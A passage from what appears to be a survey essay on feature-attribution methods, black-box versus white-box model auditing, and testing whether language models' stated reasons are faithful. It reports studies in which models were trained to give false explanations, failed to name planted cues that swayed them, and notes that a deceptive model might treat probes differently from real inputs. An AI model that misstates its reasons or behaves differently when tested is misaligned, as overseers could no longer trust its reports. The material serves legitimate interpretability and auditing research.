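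How much a reader can learn from a score depends on what they already know about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone allows. They prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample without changing those quantities.

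SHAP becomes informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, because a tree with $K$ levels can give at most $2^K$ different outputs. A single gradient becomes informative once there are limits on the slope and on how fast the slope changes. If the slope can change arbitrarily fast, a tiny wiggle in the function at the input can give the gradient any value. "Informative" here means only that the explanation rules out some predictions, which may not answer the reader's question. Still, this suggests that a developer who publishes attributions should also publish what is known about the model's complexity.

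### Tests on trained networks

Training may rarely produce a classifier as awkward as A, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks. They used five tabular datasets (wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, and computed attributions for 20 test inputs. They then changed each feature to 20 nearby values to see whether the output changed. For images, they tested only ten pixels per input to save time.

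The ROC curves for these results plot sensitivity against one minus specificity as the cut-off for a high score changes. Guessing gives a diagonal line, and a good test gives a curve that bends towards the top left corner. The curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients lay close to the diagonal in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks and no better on others. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The results were similar for a second task, predicting whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more.

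Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set every feature to its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that a user can't know beforehand which baseline is better. They suspect that the gradient did well on some tabular datasets because the networks trained on them were simple, so the slope at the input predicted fairly well how the network behaved nearby.

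The tabular results are more convincing than the image results. On images, the SHAP software masked groups of pixels, while the test moved one pixel at a time. LIME had to estimate a coefficient for every pixel (784 for a handwritten digit) from only 100 samples, so its failure may be due more to the sample size than to the method. The test also concerns small changes to the input, which suits the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME because they describe the model near the input. SHAP compares the output with an average over the whole dataset, and that comparison can be correct even if SHAP does poorly on small changes.

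### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model to answer it. For example, does raising the watermark's brightness by up to 0.05 ever raise the output by at least 0.01? The tester tries $n$ random increases in that range and flags the watermark if any of them raises the output by that much. The test never flags a watermark that has no such effect, so its specificity is 100%. Unlike the statistical tests with error control, it doesn't need a model of how the features are distributed.

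To know how often the test misses a real effect, the tester needs a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change. Call the width of the range $\delta$ and the smallest rise that matters $\varepsilon$. If the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must still be above its starting level everywhere within $\varepsilon/L$ of that point. A random query lands in this stretch with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, which gives

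$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, and five queries find it 92% of the time.

The formula overestimates each query's chance of success if the effect is largest at the end of the range, because half of the stretch then lies outside the range. Each query then has only a 20% chance, and the tester needs 11 queries to pass 90%. This matters little for one feature but a lot for several tested together. For ten watermark pixels, the formula gives each query a chance of $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 9,500. Reaching 90% then takes about 22,000 queries, which Bilodeau and colleagues put at roughly 20,000. If the effect is largest where all ten pixels are at the end of their range, the chance falls to $0.2^{10}$, and the tester needs more than 22 million queries.

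A regular grid is safer. With three evenly spaced values per pixel, every combination in the range lies within 0.0084 of a query on each pixel. If the output can't change by more than the largest change in any one pixel, a rise of 0.01 is certain to show up. The grid takes $3^{10}$, or 59,049, queries. Testing the pixels one at a time would take only 30 but could miss pixels that duplicate each other's effect, like the shadows on the two lungs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for joint testing grows exponentially for any method that has to work for every model in a rich class with a given limit on how fast the output can change.

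A clean result guarantees only that the output doesn't rise by the chosen amount, within the chosen range, around one input. This guarantee depends on $L$, which someone who can only query a commercial model is unlikely to know. A random forest has no finite $L$ because its output jumps. Without $L$, a clean result shows only that the tester found no such rise at the values tried.

### Equally good models, opposite rankings

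Direct queries can settle what one model does, but the answer may change when its developer retrains it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit on rankings that are meant to hold across such retrained models. They consider three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher attribution in that model.
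- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

The proof assumes that for two collinear (strongly correlated) features $j$ and $k$, one model gives $j$ the higher attribution and another gives it to $k$. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property. Suppose a complete ranking puts $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ above $k$ for the second model, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument works if the ranking puts $k$ above $j$, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

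A computer has verified every step of the proof, using the Lean system. The core result assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds if the two features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping their roles in a model then produces an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped. If the first model ranks one feature above the other, the second reverses that order.

The ranking of two features flips between retrained models when the features are both correlated and about equally important. Correlation alone isn't enough, although the paper's subtitle names only collinearity. In loan data from Lending Club, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order stayed the same in every retrained model because age contributed about three times as much.

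The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is about different models that share a score, while this one is about equally good models with different scores. Either problem can occur without the other. In a linear model, the scores reveal the weights, but retraining on slightly different data can shift weight between two correlated features and reverse their ranking. In a neural network with unrelated features of very different importance, the ranking may never change, but a score may still fail to show whether the output responds to small changes in a feature. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, since SHAP has both.

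### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models, each a sum of many small decision trees, on a breast cancer dataset. Two features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Which of the two ranked as more important differed in 48% of model pairs, close to the 50% expected from chance. Each model had its own split into training and test data, which inflated the disagreement. When all the models used the same split, the number of feature pairs with unstable rankings fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

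In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. However, a dataset counted if it had even one unstable pair of features, and datasets with more features have more pairs. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The survey also set no minimum importance, so an unstable pair could be two features that hardly matter.

The cause in boosted trees is fairly well understood. In a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads argue that each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones, which favours whichever correlated feature the first trees happened to choose. A bigger model makes this worse. In simulations with a correlation of 0.9, rankings from a single model of about 15,000 trees agreed less from run to run (stability score 0.938) than those from an ordinary tuned model (0.958).

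Neural networks have the problem too. On the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs were unstable across 20 networks. To check that this wasn't just sampling noise from Kernel SHAP, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times and found only 11% of pairs unstable. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, attribution maps from models that differed only in random seed had an average correlation of 0.52, although all the models performed well.

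Two models can have different explanations that are both correct. In a simulated lending system with 25 models, 43% of rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on the model. Caraker and colleagues treat such cases as unreliable explanations, and compare fairness audits under these conditions to a coin flip. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model with exact SHAP values will get the same ranking. If they examine two retrained models and disagree, the models may really rely on different features.

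### Averaging over models

The way out that Caraker and colleagues propose is to give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models independently and averages the size of each feature's SHAP values. Interchangeable features have the same expected average, so the method reports a tie. Averages over a finite number of models are rarely identical, so a user needs a rule for declaring ties. Caraker and colleagues suggest computing

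$$Z_{jk} = \frac{|\bar\phi_j - \bar\phi_k|}{\hat\sigma_{jk}/\sqrt{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of models, $\bar\phi$ is an average attribution, and $\hat\sigma_{jk}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two attributions across models. A value below 1.96 means that the data don't support an order.

DASH also varies the training settings and selects models that use different features, but most of its gain in stability seems to come from averaging. At a correlation of 0.9 in the simulations, DASH and plain averaging over random seeds both had a stability of about 0.98. On the breast cancer data, DASH was somewhat more stable than plain averaging (0.925 compared with 0.862), while a single tuned model scored 0.376.

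Ranking features with similar attribution scores reliably takes many models. For worst perimeter and worst area, averages over 10 models gave different orders 45% of the time, and averages over 25 did so 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement with 50 models, but they had only 50 to draw from, so each average presumably used the same models. By their formula, getting this pair in the right order 95% of the time takes about 120 models.

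Averaging scores over models can also give credit to a feature that a particular model doesn't use. Suppose a lab trains two equally accurate models on correlated features, one that returns $x_1$ and one that returns $x_2$. If both features average zero, SHAP with independent replacement gives them scores of 1 and 0 for the first model at the input $(1,1)$, and 0 and 1 for the second. The average is 0.5 for each feature, so if the lab deploys the first model, half of the credit goes to $x_2$, which that model doesn't use. Training more models won't correct this. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values next to the average, with a warning about which rankings are unstable.

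## What is lost when the explainer cannot see inside the model?

The developer of a pneumonia classifier can compute its gradients, retrain it, and inspect its activations (the numbers passed between its layers). An outside auditor can often only send inputs and receive outputs through an API. The auditor needs more queries for each explanation, can't use remedies that change the model, and can't inspect the computation behind a strange response. How much this matters depends on the task, because white-box explainers, which read the model's internals, also credit features that the model ignores.

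### What a gradient costs

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With access to the model, one forward pass and one backward pass give the derivative of the output with respect to all of them. Without access, an explainer can estimate the derivatives with finite differences, by querying the model on the original image, then changing each value slightly in turn and recording how much the output changes. This takes 150,529 queries, or about 25 minutes at 100 queries a second. Integrated Gradients with 16 steps would take 2.4 million queries.

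Black-box explainers avoid this cost by grouping pixels or sampling random masks. For the ImageNet-9 audit, You lists the number of times each method runs the model per image:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16 | 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 16 | 16 |
| DECAF | 18 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 49 | 0 |
| RISE | 256 | 0 |

RISE scores each pixel by the model's average output over random masks that leave it visible.

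These calls yield different amounts of information. Integrated Gradients scores every input value, while 49 occlusion calls can score at most 49 patches. DECAF tracks the response as a pair of images appears over nine stages, so it needs 18 calls to test one factor. Testing 49 patches this way would take 450 calls, even if every test reused the same nine versions of the unaltered image.

Fewer calls to the model don't always mean less time. A backward pass has to keep the results of the forward pass in memory, which takes a lot of space for large models. In one test on an image model with about a billion parameters, a short DECAF run matched a strong gradient-based method in less than a quarter of the time and with less than half the memory.

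Grouping pixels also produces false positives. With 49 equal patches, each patch is 32 by 32 pixels. If the classifier responds to a 10 by 10 stamp inside one of them, occlusion credits all 1,024 pixels in the patch, including the 924 outside the stamp. Cai and Wunder (2023), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, point out a different problem with patches that follow the outlines in an image. Image classifiers often rely on edges, and because the patches' borders run along those edges, an explanation may miss part of an edge or include irrelevant pixels next to it.

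### Estimating gradients from queries

Cai and Wunder's own method, GEEX, scores single pixels without internal access. It adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the input and estimates the gradient from the outputs:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x+\varepsilon^{(k)}\big)\,\frac{\varepsilon_i^{(k)}}{\sigma^2}$$

With enough queries, this gives the same score as C-LIME. GEEX then averages these estimates along the path from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does with exact gradients.

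The number of input values determines how well this works. GEEX uses noise in opposite pairs, $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$. For a linear model with $d$ inputs and $m$ such pairs, the typical error of the whole estimate, relative to the length of the true gradient, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+1}{m}}$$

Cai and Wunder used 5,000 queries per explanation, or 2,500 pairs. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the error is 56% of the gradient's length. For the larger photographs in their ImageNet test, with 268,203 values, the error is ten times the gradient's length. The calculation assumes a linear network, which real networks aren't, but it shows why the method has to be modified for large images. GEEX therefore blurs the noise, so that neighbouring pixels change together. Cai and Wunder acknowledge that this makes the explanation more useful but less correct.

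They used a deletion test to compare the methods, which has the weaknesses described earlier. The score is the average share of the model's confidence lost as the top-ranked pixels are replaced with the baseline. On digits, GEEX scored 0.947 and Integrated Gradients 0.943. On ImageNet, GEEX scored 0.795 and Integrated Gradients 0.881, and the gap narrowed as GEEX made more queries. SmoothGrad, despite full access to the model, scored 0.378, slightly below the 0.400 for a random order of pixels. When pixels were replaced with noise instead, SmoothGrad scored 0.856 and a random order 0.743.

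*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, describes an experiment in which someone trying to copy a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with either 10 gradients or 1,000 labels. For larger networks, gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold. Labels carry less information than full probabilities, so the advantage of gradients over probabilities is probably smaller. An API could return gradients while keeping the weights secret, which would spare auditors most of the extra queries, but a company might refuse because gradients also make its model easier to copy.

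### Remedies that need the model

An auditor with only API access can't leave out the tokens of masked patches, retrain the classifier on masked images, or run Remove and Retrain. The auditor can still use MCal if the API returns a score for every class.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that auditors with access to a model's internals can fine-tune it, attack it more effectively and interpret it more thoroughly. It also argues that auditors should see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. That information could be as useful as the weights for detecting false attributions, because an auditor who knows that one hospital stamped its X-rays, for example, knows to test whether the model relies on the stamp.

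Retraining a classifier to tolerate masks produces a different classifier, which is a drawback even for those who can do it. Explanations of the retrained version may contain fewer false positives, but they describe only that version. This is fine if the developer deploys it, but the explanations don't establish what the previous version relied on when it rejected someone's loan application last year.

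An auditor can sometimes find a fault through an API but still need the training data to fix it. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo et al., 2026) searches for descriptions that a classifier associates with a class, using only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier scores the picture. The language model then revises the description to raise the score. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is correlated with the type of bird, the search produced "branch" for land birds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers then used such descriptions to retrain a classifier, which reached 88.6% accuracy on the group of images it handled worst. But the retraining used the original images, which the search had not needed.

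The search is slow. Each class takes up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds, or just over four hours, on two powerful processors. The search can also produce false positives. An image generator asked for a duck will probably draw water, so water may appear in the high-scoring pictures even if the classifier ignores it. Testing the classifier on the same bird against different backgrounds would show whether the water affects its score.

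### Checking a strange response

In an earlier example, a grey square over the collarbone lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia. An auditor with only API access can try squares of other colours or fill the area with plausible bone. If the drop disappears, the grey square itself probably caused it. If it remains, the auditor still can't tell whether the classifier uses the collarbone or reacts to any alteration there.

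A developer with access to the model's internals could find the units that respond to the square, check whether they ever respond to real X-rays, and switch them off to see whether the drop disappears. This evidence isn't conclusive, because other components may carry the same information, but someone with only API access can't collect it. A deceptive model may also treat probes differently from real inputs, in which case its responses to probes would be poor evidence of how it normally behaves.

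*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box audits on the grounds that their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That is an advantage when the auditor submits realistic inputs, but it doesn't help much with a half-black X-ray, which no hospital would submit.

When a black-box explanation is wrong, the fault could lie with the model or with the explainer's approximation. Arreche and Abdallah (2025) make this point in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*. They claim that white-box explainers have a clear advantage because a wrong white-box explanation must mean something is wrong with the model, but a wrong white-box explanation doesn't have to mean that.

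### A false positive with full access

A small example shows why. Suppose a model has two features, each of which is always 0 or 1 in real data, and returns

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min\big(1,\; x_1(1+x_2)\big)$$

On all four real inputs, the output equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect on them. Integrated Gradients moves from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ through inputs such as $(0.5, 0.5)$, where raising $x_2$ raises the output. The output reaches its cap 61.8% of the way along the path. Adding up the gradients before that point gives $x_1$ a score of 0.81 and $x_2$ a score of 0.19. Occlusion compares only real inputs here, and gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

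In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in 14 neural networks whose workings they knew completely, because they had set every weight by hand. Each network takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and outputs 1 if the molecule contains a particular chemical group. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. Setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, so the zero baseline avoids the problems that grey squares cause in photographs.

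For 11 of the 14 networks, Integrated Gradients ranked every atom in the group above every atom outside it on every molecule tested. For one of the others, it failed on about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced one of these failures to a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours, one of which lies outside the group. The network has separate circuits for nitrogen atoms with three and four carbon neighbours. One circuit detects the group when the extra carbon is present and the other when it is absent, so the network outputs 1 either way.

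Integrated Gradients scales the whole molecule by a factor $\alpha$ that rises from 0 to 1, so it also queries the network on molecules with, in effect, 97% of each atom. The unit that detects four carbon neighbours then has the value

$$\max(0,\; 4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

The cube appears because the method scales the sender, the receiver and the bond, and each message between atoms multiplies all three. The unit stays at zero until $\alpha$ is about 0.91. Above that, slightly increasing the value for the extra carbon raises the unit, and the change passes through the later layers to the output. The gradient with respect to the extra carbon spikes briefly near $\alpha = 0.98$, which is enough to rank the carbon above two atoms that belong to the group. Querying the model once with the whole extra carbon removed would have shown that the output doesn't depend on it.

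Matuszek and colleagues also built a second network for one of the chemical groups, with redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. It makes the same predictions as the first on real molecules, but Integrated Gradients also credits atoms outside the group. Someone who wants to know which atoms affect the predictions should get the same answer for both networks. Here, access to the internals makes the explanations differ in a way that doesn't matter on any real molecule.

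These hand-built networks can't show how often trained networks cause such errors, and Matuszek and colleagues warn against using them to rank explainers. Integrated Gradients was still the most accurate of the methods they tested. The plain gradient, which also uses the model's internals, failed on the same networks because their output is flat around a real molecule.

### Are white-box explanations more accurate?

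In comparisons with black-box explainers, the choice of method often matters more than access to the model's internals. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, trained networks with 12 inputs to compute logical formulas that used between 3 and 10 of them. They defined the correct credit for an input as its degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before changing this one flips the answer. Suppose an alarm sounds if either lung has a shadow, and both do. Removing one shadow stops the alarm only if the other is already gone, so $k = 1$ and each shadow has a responsibility of ½.

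The black-box method B-ReX masks groups of inputs in combination, then divides the groups that matter into smaller ones. Each explainer's score is the distance between its distribution of credit and the correct one, so lower is better. On the hardest formulas, with 10 variables, B-ReX scored 0.072 and Integrated Gradients 0.105, but Shapley values estimated from queries scored 0.269 and Kernel SHAP 0.303. The comparison favours B-ReX because it was the only one of these methods designed to estimate responsibility. With just 12 inputs, its extra queries also took little compute.

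The inversion scores from Tan and colleagues, where lower is better, also show no consistent advantage for access to the model's internals. On tabular data, Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's gradients, scored 27.6% for a neural network, slightly worse than SHAP, LIME and occlusion, which scored between 25.7% and 26.8%. It was the best of the four on images, at 44.0%, and the worst of three on text, at 62.3%. The score has problems of its own, but these results give no sign that access to the internals is enough to prevent false credit.

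### Predicting what a model will do

A more practical test is whether internal access helps someone predict the model's decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, each to follow a hidden rule. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the input's ten fields. Some models read a description of a car, with fields such as colour, price and horsepower, and answered yes or no to buying it. Others chose films or judged whether a request broke a policy.

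The models also differed in how they were trained to explain their answers. One third were trained to give the true reason for each answer, one third were trained to give a false reason based on fields outside the rule, and one third were not trained to explain their answers. Zhong and colleagues varied this training because a model that gives its rule when asked can make any tool look useful.

An AI agent then received ten random inputs with the model's answers. In most conditions, it also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same inputs. One language model wrote down the rule it inferred, and another applied that rule to 90 new inputs. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that the inferred rule predicted. The F1 score compares the fields in the inferred rule with those in the true rule, and falls when fields are wrong or missing. If the true rule uses two fields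 and the agent names both plus a third, the F1 score is 80%.

The table shows accuracy and F1, both in percent:

| Extra information | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 / 61.6 | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 64.2 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 / 65.7 | 81.8 / 80.5 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| Gradient | 77.9 / 73.6 | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 / 78.4 | 79.4 / 75.7 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
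| Logit lens | 74.6 / 62.1 | 72.8 / 60.4 | 75.5 / 65.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 / 63.2 | 72.0 / 58.2 | 74.9 / 64.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 / 60.2 | 70.7 / 57.0 | 75.5 / 65.6 |

Relevance patching is a variant of the gradient with a modified backward pass. The logit lens converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would predict, and circuit tracing follows how internal components influence one another.

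When the models' stated reasons were true, reading them worked best. When the reasons were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points of accuracy, and the other tools added almost nothing. The gradient methods helped much more with finding the right fields. Without trained explanations, relevance patching raised F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7, because predicting the answers also requires the thresholds, such as the price above which the model's answer is no. Rules with four fields have 15 decision points, and every method predicted only 57% to 61% of the answers on them.

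Zhong and colleagues also examined why most of the tools failed. For the car models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether a field was in the rule, after accounting for which field it was and its value. The share was 56% for relevance patching and 19% for the gradient, but no more than 2.3% for the other tools. Almost half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens mostly picked up what the model represented, which includes fields that have no effect on its answer, so treating its scores as attributions would produce many false positives.

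We can learn less about perturbation from these results, because the agent without tools saw random inputs and could not choose its own. If a rule uses only one field, a tester could query one car with every field at its lowest value or first option and another with every field at the opposite extreme, and the answers would differ. Swapping half of the remaining candidate fields at a time would then identify the right one in at most four more queries. If the field is a number, the last four of the ten queries would narrow its threshold to a sixteenth of its range. Rules with several fields are harder to identify, but Zhong and colleagues expect chosen queries to help there too, since random ones often miss informative branches.

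Even with random queries, a better method of inference recovered much of the difference. One program used no internal information but relied on the fact that the rule was a decision tree. It took a majority vote among many trees consistent with the ten answers. Its accuracy was 77.1% on models without trained explanations and 78.5% on models with false ones, about the same as the plain gradient. Its F1 scores, 68.0% and 70.7%, were lower than those of both gradient methods. The gradient's clearest advantage is therefore in finding which fields the model uses.

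Part of that advantage comes from the number of comparisons. One gradient scores all ten fields, so gradients for ten inputs give 100 scores. Changing each field once in each of ten inputs would take 110 queries. Consistent with this, relevance patching added about 10 points of accuracy when the agent saw only three inputs, and this gain shrank as the number of inputs grew.

### When is access worth having?

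Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's answer to a new input $X$, $D$ the queries and answers so far, $V$ the model's stated reasons, and $W$ the output of the tool. For the best possible use of the information, the gain in accuracy from adding $W$ satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which here measures how much $W$ reveals about $Y$ that the rest does not. If the queries already determine the answer, the gain is zero.

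Queries on realistic inputs directly measure whether the model ignores a feature, so with few features and cheap queries, internal access adds little.

Access to the model's internals matters more when there are many features, or when the auditor has to prove that an effect is absent. Such a proof needs the limit $L$ described earlier. For many neural networks, an auditor with the weights can calculate a valid $L$ by finding the most that each layer can stretch a change in its input and multiplying those factors. The result is often too loose to be useful, but an auditor with only an API can't calculate it.

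Gradients and queries also work well together. Checking 100 patches one at a time and in pairs takes 5,050 altered images. If Integrated Gradients first narrows the list to ten patches, the same check takes 55, and it can expose false credit of the kind found in *WOMBAT*. Using the plain gradient to make the list would be riskier, because if either of two lung shadows is enough to keep the output high, both could have a gradient of zero and the auditor would never test them.

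## Can changing the input expose false reasons in a language model's written explanation?

If a chatbot refuses a request and writes "I refused because you mentioned your neighbour", it is giving a feature attribution in words, naming one part of the prompt as the cause of the refusal. The attribution is a false positive if mentioning the neighbour made no difference. Such errors matter because people tend to believe stated reasons. In *Pando*, an agent that read models' false reasons predicted the models' answers slightly worse than an agent that read no reasons.

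Anyone who can query the chatbot can test the reason. The tester first uses it to predict how the chatbot will respond to a different prompt. In this case, the prediction is that the chatbot will refuse less often if the user doesn't mention the neighbour. The tester then removes the neighbour from the prompt, collects several answers to each version, and compares the refusal rates.

### Testing one refusal

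Suppose the prompt is "My neighbour is away this week. How do I open a pin tumbler lock without the key?" The tester tries several versions of the first sentence and collects 30 answers to each. The counts are invented:

| First sentence | Refusals |
|---|---|
| My neighbour is away this week. (original) | 24 of 30 |
| None | 5 of 30 |
| My sister is away this week. | 23 of 30 |
| My neighbour is home this week. | 6 of 30 |
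| This week my neighbour is away. | 22 of 30 |

Deleting the sentence cuts the refusal rate from 80% to 17%. This drop is consistent with the stated reason but doesn't confirm it, because the deletion removes both the neighbour and the neighbour's absence. The next two edits test these separately. Replacing the neighbour with a sister barely changes the refusal rate, while saying that the neighbour is home lowers it almost as much as deleting the sentence. The chatbot refuses because someone is away, so the reason it gave is wrong.

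The last row is a control that changes the word order but not the meaning. It shows that a difference of one or two refusals means little. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of written explanations rarely measure this sensitivity to wording separately, although even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model's answers less accurate.

Sampling noise can also mislead, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot refuses half the time whatever the first sentence is. A tester who collects one response to each version will see a refusal turn into an answer in a quarter of tests. With 10 responses to each version, the refusal rates will differ by at least 30 percentage points in 26% of tests. With 30 responses to each, this happens in about 3% of tests. Noise can hide real effects too. If an edit cuts the refusal rate from 80%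 to 20%, a tester who collects one response to each version will still get two refusals 16% of the time.

A true reason can fail the test if the prompt contains another sufficient reason for the same response. If the user had also written "without anyone noticing", the chatbot might refuse just as often with the neighbour at home, like the classifier that needs a shadow on only one lung. The tester must also decide how much to change the prompt, which raises the same problems as choosing a perturbation strength.

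Letting the model write the edit doesn't solve these problems. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that asking models to name their evidence before editing a text made the edits smaller and more like a person's choices, but less faithful to the models' behaviour.

### Testing thousands of explanations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) automates this kind of test. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most from real chatbot conversations. An investigator model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the answers to a prompt and writes a yes/no question that detects it. The investigator then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, and another model checks every new answer with the same question.

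In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57% of answers. Removing all the surrounding code made no real difference, so the parameter names were causing the mistake.

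CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. These thresholds make noise unlikely to produce a wrong label. If an edit had no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, a 50-point change would appear in about 1 of 7,000 tests. The false claims are still plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth testing.

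The system also checks for edits that change too much. One model describes each edit without seeing its result and flags edits that alter several things at once, which removes about 10% of claims. Another reproduces the result from the description alone about 90% of the time. A further filter drops cases with only a vague explanation. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after this filtering and an even split between true and false claims.

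Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models' explanations of their own behaviour help predict it. They collected explanations from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They then gave five other models a conversation with one of these models and asked them to judge claims about that model's behaviour. Adding the model's own explanation didn't improve their predictions.

A second test used planted cues, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The cue had changed the model's answer in half the cases and made no difference to it in the other half. Qwen3-8B's errors were usually false negatives, in which it didn't name a cue that had changed its answer. It named such cues as a reason only 9% of the time on exam questions and 1% of the time on moral judgements, where the cue was the user's own opinion.

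Training on CHIVE's explanations replaced this error with the opposite one. On moral judgements, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the cue in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't. The larger model learned to distinguish the two kinds of case better, citing the cue in 61% and 31% of them respectively.

CHIVE also found false reasons that nobody had planted. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. The show was just as popular as before, so popularity can't be the main reason. It may still have helped, and a tester would have to put an obscure show at the top to rule that out.

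### What training on predictions gains

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two models to answer Yes or No to claims about their own behaviour, using about 37,000 claims for the smaller model and 40,000 for the larger. They then tested the models on the planted cues, which the training had not included, by asking whether removing the cue would change the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the same questions after reading the conversation. The table shows the percentage of Yes answers, first when the cue had mattered and then when it hadn't.

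| Model explained | Who answers | Moral judgements | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, untrained | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| | Itself, trained | 82 / 9 | 83 / 53 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67 / 12 | 75 / 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Itself, untrained | 0 / 0 | 19 / 1 |
| | Itself, trained | 11 / 0 | 45 / 1 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 / 3 | 62 / 3 |

Before training, the small model said Yes to almost everything, so its answers were uninformative. Training helped a lot on moral judgements, but on exam questions the model still gave a false alarm more than half the time. The large model rarely gave false alarms but missed most of the cases where the cue had mattered. After training on tens of thousands of examples of its own behaviour, each model scored within 0.03 of Opus, an outside model reading the conversation, on new CHIVE claims. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

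### A more favourable result

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that explanations do help. They wrote out records from seven datasets as short descriptions, for example of a patient who may have heart disease, and asked 18 models for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the decision on a similar case, with and without the explanation. If $A$ is the accuracy of these predictions, the normalized simulatability gain is

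$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

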